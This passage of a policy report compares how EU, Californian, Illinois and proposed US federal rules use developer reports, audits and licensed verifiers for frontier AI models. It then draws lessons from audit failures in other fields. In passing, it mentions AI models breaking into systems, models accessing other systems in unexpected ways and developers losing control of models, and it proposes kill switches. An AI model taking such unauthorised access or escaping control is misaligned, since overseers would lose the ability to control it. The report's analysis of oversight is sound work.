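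The Commission can test a model and request records under Article 91, and each power covers something different that a certificate might have covered. Testing can reveal what the model does, but the Commission needs the records to find out whether the developer ran every test its safety framework required before release. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

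Article 91 doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests, so the public may not learn how often it makes them. Under the rules on AI systems, by contrast, the AI Office must publish its decision when it finds that a system breaks the rules or makes a company's promises binding. Those rules also give it the right to inspect premises, which Articles 91 and 92 don't provide for models. Even if they did, many of the important records would be in the United States, where the EU's inspection power doesn't apply.

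### A frontier model under the Code

Suppose an American developer has signed the Code and is about to release a model that is much better at finding software vulnerabilities than its predecessor, so the "similarly safe" exception is unavailable. The developer notifies the Commission that the model has crossed the computing threshold, runs its own tests, and hires an outside evaluator, which spends a month attacking the safeguards. The developer then writes a report on the model's risks, explaining why it considers them acceptable. By signing the Code, it committed to giving the AI Office this report by the time it releases the model.

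Only the developer vouches for the model as a whole. The evaluator has seen the model and perhaps some internal records, the AI Office has the report, and business customers have the technical information they need to build on the model. Nobody has issued a certificate, and the developer can release the model before the AI Office finishes reading the report.

Suppose an official notices that the report gives a success rate for attacks on the safeguards but not the number of attempts. The Commission can ask for the complete results, the evaluator's report and the records of who approved the release. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can have its own experts repeat the attacks. Outsiders never learned how many attempts lay behind the figure of over 99% that Anthropic gave for its new classifier in June 2026. Under EU law, the Commission would have had a clear right to find out, but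 no duty to tell anyone else.

All of this could take months, while the model is already in use. The Commission could still order the developer to withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but if the developer had published the weights, other people would still have copies.

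## What attestations and audits count for in US law

No US statute requires a developer to pass an audit or hold a certificate before releasing a frontier model. California and New York rely on what developers publish about themselves. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and a bill in Congress would add government-licensed assessors for the largest companies. Even under the bill, a bad finding would not by itself stop a developer from offering a model to customers.

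### Reports that developers write about themselves

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

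The developer must publish the report before or when it makes the model available to third parties. The report covers basic facts such as the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, so a customer can find out whether anyone outside the company tested the model. But a developer that used no outside evaluators can report that and release the model anyway. It can also publish the report at the moment of release, which leaves no time for anyone to question it beforehand.

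Large developers also send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The state therefore has more information than the public, but the developers still write all of it.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that misstates its catastrophic risks or breaks its own framework. The law exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. If Anthropic had sincerely denied its models' break-ins before discovering them, the exemption might well have covered that denial. The exemption is fair to honest developers, but it leaves the state little recourse against one that hasn't looked hard enough for problems, unless the attorney general can show that not looking harder was unreasonable.

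New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes much the same duties from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires developers to have an outsider confirm what they publish. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both laws with others that generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

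Every covered developer must publish a report, so publishing one is not evidence that the developer is careful. The report's contents can be evidence of care, particularly if they name an outside evaluator that has published its own findings. Neither law protects developers from lawsuits in return for publishing, so a court has no reason to treat the report as more than the company's own account.

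### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The rest of the law is closely modelled on California's and New York's, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). SB 315 uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law.

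The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. The Act has only a few rules about who the auditor may be. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

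Illinois doesn't license auditors, keep a list of them or approve the developer's choice. The Act doesn't explain whether "financial interest" covers more than a shareholding, so an accounting firm that earned $50 million a year from a developer for tax advice might argue that it had no such interest. Homewood and colleagues advised against using reviewers who sell the company other services, but the Act doesn't clearly prohibit it. The Act also sets no waiting period for staff who move between the auditor and the developer.

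The Act is much stronger on access. The auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for documents that would help a thief or an attacker. But if the auditor can't keep copies, another expert may have trouble checking the work later, which weakens the audit as independent evidence.

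The auditor's report has to assess whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks, identify and explain any material deviations, and describe the developer's internal controls in detail. It also describes the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and discloses conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. The report would give far more information than Anthropic's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's register, which gives little beyond a standard and a date.

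Most of the audit concerns whether the developer follows its own framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, but the developer sets its own thresholds. A developer with very lenient thresholds could pass every year. The audit might go further because the audited section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took that ban seriously would have to check whether the developer's public claims about its models are true, which would mean examining test results as well as procedures. The Act doesn't explicitly require this, and an auditor working for a fixed fee might not do the extra work.

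#### What Illinois officials get to see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why.

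Illinois officials can also request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because a separate clause exempts any the state holds from freedom-of-information requests. But the Act doesn't give officials a clear right to an unredacted report outside a lawsuit. This is odd, because the attorney general would need to read the redacted passages to judge whether the developer had good reason to remove them. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

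A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The embarrassment of a published finding will probably matter more than the fine, as long as redactions don't hide the finding.

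A licensing authority also may not learn much about the newest model from an audit. If an auditor finishes in March and the developer releases a much more capable model in April, the Act doesn't require the developer to bring the auditor back before the release. The developer must hire an auditor each year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the next audit. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, Illinois asks for nearly the access of a comprehensive review but gives the auditor no more power over the company's plans than a minimalist review would.

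From January 2027, Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, a requirement that resembles an access licence. The information the Act lists for the statement is the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a developer that files it and pays the fee has not shown anything about safety.

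Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of compliance with its own, provided the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter and include independent audits. A developer that chose this option and broke the federal rules would also be breaking Illinois law. The state could therefore rely on the federal system without having to rely on a company's own claims of compliance.

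### California licenses the auditors instead

California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organizations, the private assessors that Fathom and its allies had campaigned for. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or a verification organization.

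#### Registration under AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an applicant gives the Agency its name and any accreditations, and describes its services and the standards it uses. The Agency doesn't test the applicant's competence, and it must state publicly that registration isn't an endorsement.

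The rules on how registered auditors work are more demanding than Illinois's:

- An auditor can't take on a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It can't audit controls or systems that it helped to design or run.
- It can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
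- Staff can't seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

The last rule was stricter in earlier versions of the bill, which barred auditors from accepting a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start work for the developer as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to be hired therefore has a reason to go easy on the developer, even if they don't discuss a job until the audit is over.

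Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules, and the rules on what a report must contain, by following their profession's standards. If the Agency finds that an accounting firm has broken the law, the state accountancy board investigates. Other auditors can lose their registration, though the Agency must first give them a chance to fix the problem or contest its decision.

An auditor's report must set out its results with supporting documentation and disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. The disclosure requirement is one of the best provisions in either law, because a certificate normally doesn't show that a developer refused to hand over records. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer that commissioned it, so a customer or foreign regulator will see the gaps only if the developer shares the report.

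AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep the report and the documentation behind it for at least 10 years. This preserves evidence that could be valuable if an injured person sues, but does not disclose it.

#### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier. The Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating an independent verification organization (IVO), including technical expertise, management of conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. An IVO may charge the developer a market rate, but its fee can't depend on the result. The Agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that misrepresent their work, fail to keep adequate records or have poor cybersecurity.

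Each IVO reports annually to the Agency and the Legislature, but only on its methods, its funding and governance, and changes to its application. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, contains no duty to report what the IVO found at any developer. The Agency would struggle to spot a lenient IVO from these reports, because it would need audit results to compare with what later went wrong.

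The final law also moved the audits away from the models. Earlier wording in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system or model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted definition covers only internal controls, processes and systems. Auditors will be easier to find for this narrower job, which accountants already know how to do, but a clean audit will be weaker evidence about how a model behaves.

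SB 813 calls for the Agency to avoid making companies repeat similar work. The legal publisher Mondaq expects that developers can reuse some earlier audits, such as those under ISO/IEC 42001, after checking what those audits leave out. Reuse would save money, but management-system certificates would then replace part of an audit that may later come up in court.

#### How an audit affects a lawsuit

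The Legislature weakened the liability protection in SB 813 before passing it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model, though the bill's text made certification an affirmative defence. The next version replaced that defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the enacted law, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

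Suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. Under the first version, the developer could defeat the claim by proving that the model was certified at the time. Under the second, the court would assume that the developer had been careful, and the hospital would have to prove otherwise. Under the enacted law, the developer can tell the court that it had an audit, and the court decides how much that matters. The hospital can ask for the audit report and argue that the auditor missed the problem, or found it and the developer did nothing.

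The clause refers to whether an audit was performed, not to its result, so an audit that found serious failures is just as relevant as a clean one and may help the hospital more than the developer. The clause also doesn't mention IVOs. It requires only that the audit follow a standard identified under SB 813, so an ordinary registered auditor might be enough. If so, developers would have less reason to pay extra for an IVO.

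Mondaq considers the exact meaning of "relevant to, but not conclusive of" unclear, and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Judges will have to settle this. Even on the reading most favourable to developers, a court can examine whether the certificate was justified, which addresses much of the concern that a careless verifier could cause an injured person to lose their case. But fewer developers will volunteer as a result. A company that expects an unflattering audit has good reason not to commission one, since a court might later order it to hand over the report.

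#### Executive Order N-9-26

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved up some of this system's deadlines. According to Mondaq, Executive Order N-9-26 requires the Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. The registry must also open in 2027, though Mondaq gives both May and December as the deadline. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

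The order's more ambitious part concerns what IVOs might do later. The Agency, working with national experts, had until 16 November 2026 to send the governor's office recommendations on four ideas:

- placing IVO staff inside frontier developers
- having IVOs verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models
- wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model

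The second idea would change SB 53 the most, because an outsider would check the report that a developer now writes about itself. Mondaq describes the experts' task as assessing feasibility and efficacy, so the order itself doesn't impose any of this on developers. The order also calls for advice on the work of organisations that don't exist yet, since no one can apply to become an IVO until the Agency publishes its requirements.

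### The FRONTIER Act

Of these proposals, only the FRONTIER Act would have a licensed assessor judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Members of both parties introduced it in the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees that day and no further action by early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill with two main tiers, and a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to fall into either. Over the previous 36 months, a large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. That averages about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending a year, including affiliates.

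The bill lets the Commerce Department raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If training became much cheaper, a company could build a dangerous model without spending enough to enter the top tier, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

#### Annual audits for large developers

Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. The rules on who may audit are almost the same as Illinois's. The main improvement is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. If those requirements were specific, a developer could no longer pass by promising very little.

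The developer would publish a redacted report and send it to the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who had asked for such reports. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day would give the audits more force than in Illinois. A month-long violation could cost up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation under SB 315.

#### Licensed verifiers for very large developers

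Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO for ongoing assessment. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the IVO would have access to unredacted records "at any time", which is broader access than Illinois gives auditors, who are entitled to what they reasonably need. The IVO would send its reports to the Under Secretary through a secure channel, so a government official would see much more than a signed attestation.

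The IVO would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The principle is sensible but very hard to apply. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year and could contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, which makes the expected loss $1 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, which makes it $10 billion. No existing test can reliably distinguish between these probabilities, so two competent IVOs could study the same evidence and disagree.

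Developers would also have an incentive to overestimate their models' benefits. The IVO would have to weigh the value of a faster coding assistant or a possible new medicine against the risk of mass deaths. These are the political choices that Hadfield and Clark wanted to leave to governments. The bill's expert panels could help, but they would advise the Under Secretary on issuing and revoking licences and would not make the individual assessments.

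To get a licence, an IVO would submit its proposed tests, its procedure for correcting deficiencies and a plan for keeping its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs remained independent.

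The rules for revoking an IVO's licence are unusually good. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on finding that the IVO's methods have become obsolete, or that models it verified don't meet the standard. If a model falls short, the IVO can still keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses, even if the client would prefer it not to. Some IVOs might list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, but a long report is easier to deal with than a false assurance.

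As in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the threat works only if the government is willing to carry it out and retests enough models to find the unsafe ones.

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have had IVOs assess large developers twice a year and let the director of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, order extra assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft also combined checking compliance and judging adequacy in one job. The FRONTIER Act separates them, which should let ordinary auditors do the easier part while scarce specialists concentrate on the largest developers.

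#### When a finding could stop a model

According to the bill's summary, a model doesn't need a favourable assessment to be released. But if an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only with fresh findings. Each order would have to include its basis and what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could also bring criminal liability.

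These rules would have forced Commerce to give Anthropic its reasons in June 2026. The bill makes such an order the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill may not prevent a repeat of what happened in June, since officials could still give a different reason, such as the diversion risks Lutnick cited.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. AB 1405 might not be blocked because it regulates auditors rather than developers. General negligence laws would still apply, and the summary mentions no protection from lawsuits for a developer with a good assessment.

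Replacing the state laws would change which companies need an audit. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would need an audit under the federal rule but not under Illinois's. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $500 million in AI spending over three years would need one under Illinois's rule but not under the federal one. The federal test seems better at identifying companies that can build frontier models, since a company with high revenue but a modest AI budget is unlikely to be able to build one.

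### The White House Accord

Courts cannot directly enforce the commitments in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. A meeting on 3 December made those commitments more concrete. CNA reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do three things by 31 December: appoint their outside auditors, create internal teams to oversee model safety, and announce a process for introducing controls that stop models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways.

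The companies promised to have minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a finished standard to audit against. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the White House's account of the meeting mentions no licence or minimum qualification for the job.

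Sending an audit to a board committee makes sense because directors can overrule managers who want to rush a release. But directors also answer to shareholders. An outside authority would learn the findings only if the company chose to share them or another law required it to.

#### What the Federal Trade Commission could do

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, so the FTC can act against a company that misleads people about what it does, though it can't enforce the Accord itself. The Commission has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. It doesn't have to prove the company intended to deceive anyone.

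Some of the Accord's promises would be much easier to use in such a case than others. If a company falsely claimed to have hired an external auditor, the FTC could disprove this from its contracts. A claim that its controls were "robust" would be harder to disprove, because the company could find experts to defend almost any set of controls. The December dates help because they turn a general pledge into statements that someone can check.

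The FTC can demand documents and testimony, so it could obtain an auditor's report that a company had kept private. If the report contradicted the company's public claims, it would be strong evidence of deception. The FTC could also pursue an auditor that sold assurances it knew to be false.

However, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5. It usually obtains an order to stop, often negotiated with the company, and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks it. In privacy cases, such orders have often required outside assessments for up to 20 years. A false claim about the Accord could therefore lead to a legally required audit, but only after the FTC had found the falsehood and won or settled a case. The Cato Institute's confidence that the agency has enough power to punish bad actors looks somewhat optimistic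 for a first offence.

A company could also avoid much of the risk by openly withdrawing from the Accord before it stopped keeping the promises. Its later conduct would be harder to call deceptive because customers would know it had withdrawn. By contrast, SB 53 and SB 315 continue to apply whatever a company announces, and they penalise even a first false statement about catastrophic risk without requiring proof that it would mislead consumers.

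### The regimes compared

The rules differ widely in how much weight they give a third party's attestation or audit, but none lets a developer use one to end an inquiry by a regulator or court.

| Regime | Who vouches | What they examine | Who sees the evidence | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer | Its own models and framework | The developer; officials get its summaries and incident reports | Fines for false statements; no protection from lawsuits |
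| SB 315, audits from 2028 | An auditor the developer chooses | Mainly adherence to the developer's framework | The auditor; officials and the public get a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million; no protection from lawsuits |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, voluntary audits | A registered auditor, which may be an IVO | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The auditor and developer, unless a court orders disclosure | A court may take the audit into account |
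| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | An auditor the developer chooses | Adherence to a framework that meets federal minimums | The auditor; officials and the public get a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | A federally licensed IVO, in addition to the auditor | Whether safeguards are adequate | The IVO, which reports to Commerce | The same fines; a finding of imminent risk can lead to a suspension |
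| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | Model safety | The auditor, with a board committee reviewing compliance | None directly; the FTC can act on deceptive claims |

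## How reliable certificates have been elsewhere, and what made them so

American audit rules mostly let a developer choose and pay its own auditor. Companies in finance and manufacturing have hired their own auditors for generations, but evidence on whether the results are reliable is limited, because finding out how many companies passed that should have failed requires repeating the auditors' work. Researchers have occasionally done this. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from scandals, which can show why a certificate failed but not how often certificates fail.

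### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The rules already included safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

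The system still worked badly. A proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people in the industry said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator believed the reports were inaccurate and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

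The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
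- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of factories audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Auditors had put 73% of the factories just below the limit, while the colleges found 19% there. Auditors presumably reported narrow passes because they attracted less suspicion than comfortable ones and cost less than taking real measurements.

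Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

These results allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio, which usually has to be guessed. About 56% of readings under the old system were actually within the limit. If auditors passed all of those, they must also have passed about 65% of the readings that should have failed. That gives a ratio of about 1.5, so a regulator could learn very little from a pass. Under the new system, auditors passed only about 14% of the readings that should have failed, which raised the ratio to about 7 and made a pass much more informative.

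Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories under the new one, so better recruitment can't explain the improvement. This suggests that choosing reputable auditors may not solve the problem, because the same firm could be fairly honest or quite dishonest depending on who had hired it and whether anyone would check.

#### The effect on pollution

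About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups of factories. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

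The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest audits mostly changed the behaviour of factories that had reason to fear punishment. If a government did not act on an honest audit of an AI developer, the developer would also have little reason to change.

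#### Why nobody can say which change mattered most

Every factory under the new system got all the changes, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Isolating the effect of random assignment would have required another group of factories with random assignment and none of the other changes. With 473 factories, the groups would have been too small for useful results.

The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect their pay. The pay change may have caused the jump, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that audit firms became more accurate at old-system factories after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients there.

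The changes probably also depend on one another. Without rechecking, auditors could have taken the higher fee and invented readings as before. Rechecking would have done less if factories had still chosen their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee hadn't covered the cost of taking measurements. The evidence from Gujarat therefore gives little support to a law that would pay AI evaluators from a common pool but let developers choose them and have nobody recheck their work.

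The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also say the colleges might have started colluding with auditors if the experiment had lasted longer. The regulator approved similar rules in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. The permanent rules include random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecking by academics.

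### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

Audits were mandatory for Gujarat's factories. When certification is voluntary, as it is under California's SB 813, its value also depends on who applies.

A company usually knows more about its own conduct than its customers do. If a certificate is easy to get, companies with something to hide may want it more than other companies do, because they have more trouble winning trust in other ways. Economists call this adverse selection, and if it is severe enough, customers would do better to avoid certified companies.

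*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports such a case. TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

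| | Sites | Sites that SiteAdvisor's tests found untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was still a bad sign when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which he did because TRUSTe's members might have had more complicated websites, with more that could go wrong in a test.

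TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an earlier version of these findings, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site could improve its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week, which TRUSTe's rules allowed. Part of the problem was scope, since TRUSTe certified privacy practices but many users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. Edelman also had a connection to the data, as a member of SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

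TRUSTe and its rival BBBOnLine both charged the websites they certified, up to $7,000 or $8,000 a year, so payment by the certified company can't explain why TRUSTe did worse. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and handle complaints satisfactorily, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from 2003 onwards led it to require any change from a member.

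BBBOnLine's better result rests on only three untrustworthy sites, too few to rule out luck. Its thoroughness also led to a backlog of applications and low membership, and the programme eventually closed to new members. In a voluntary scheme for AI developers, a strict verifier could likewise struggle to attract clients, while a lenient one could attract untrustworthy developers.

A seal can also become less reliable over time. Edelman found that none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of its members in January 2006. The trend is approximate because he had to judge past members by their recent behaviour. A plausible explanation is that the careful companies that joined early gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit.

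### Credit ratings, breast implants and the 737 MAX

Each of these failures had a different main cause, so better incentives alone would not have prevented them all.

#### Credit ratings

The rating agencies failed before 2008 mostly because they had an incentive to please the banks, which paid them and could shop around for ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

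Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise suggest that the agencies didn't simply lack the skill to do better. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

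Supervision also failed, because nobody withdrew the rating agencies' government recognition. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to accept payment upfront. Their fees then depended less on giving banks the ratings they wanted, but banks could still choose which agency to hire next time.

#### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and hundreds of thousands of women received its products. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP hid the industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

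The main failures were in the certifier's access and the scope of its checks. TÜV Rheinland checked procedures and design documents but didn't test implants or review the company's purchase records. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that the company was using the wrong silicone. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law to decide when a notified body must compensate patients.

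National courts then reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim in 2017, while a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Someone who relies on a certificate therefore can't assume they can recover their losses from a careless certifier. EU law on medical devices has since required certifiers to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

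An AI evaluator that sees only the records a developer has prepared for it is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was at PIP's factory, even if nobody is pressuring it to be lenient.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft manufacturers certify some work on its behalf. This delegation grew until Boeing was certifying 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

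Supervision was the central failure, and bad incentives made it worse. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA still reported to Boeing managers. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. When technical experts objected, managers concerned about the schedule often overruled them. Access was also a problem. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

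In 2020, Congress restricted self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. It didn't end delegation; doing so would have required the FAA to hire many more engineers. Brundage and colleagues cite the agency's difficulty matching private salaries as a reason to use private auditors. But the 737 MAX is at least as good an argument for paying government engineers more, since someone would still have to supervise the private auditors.

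### Defence contractors grade their own security

The US Defense Department has tried self-attestation on a large scale. By the end of 2017, contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements, and the department mostly took their word that they did.

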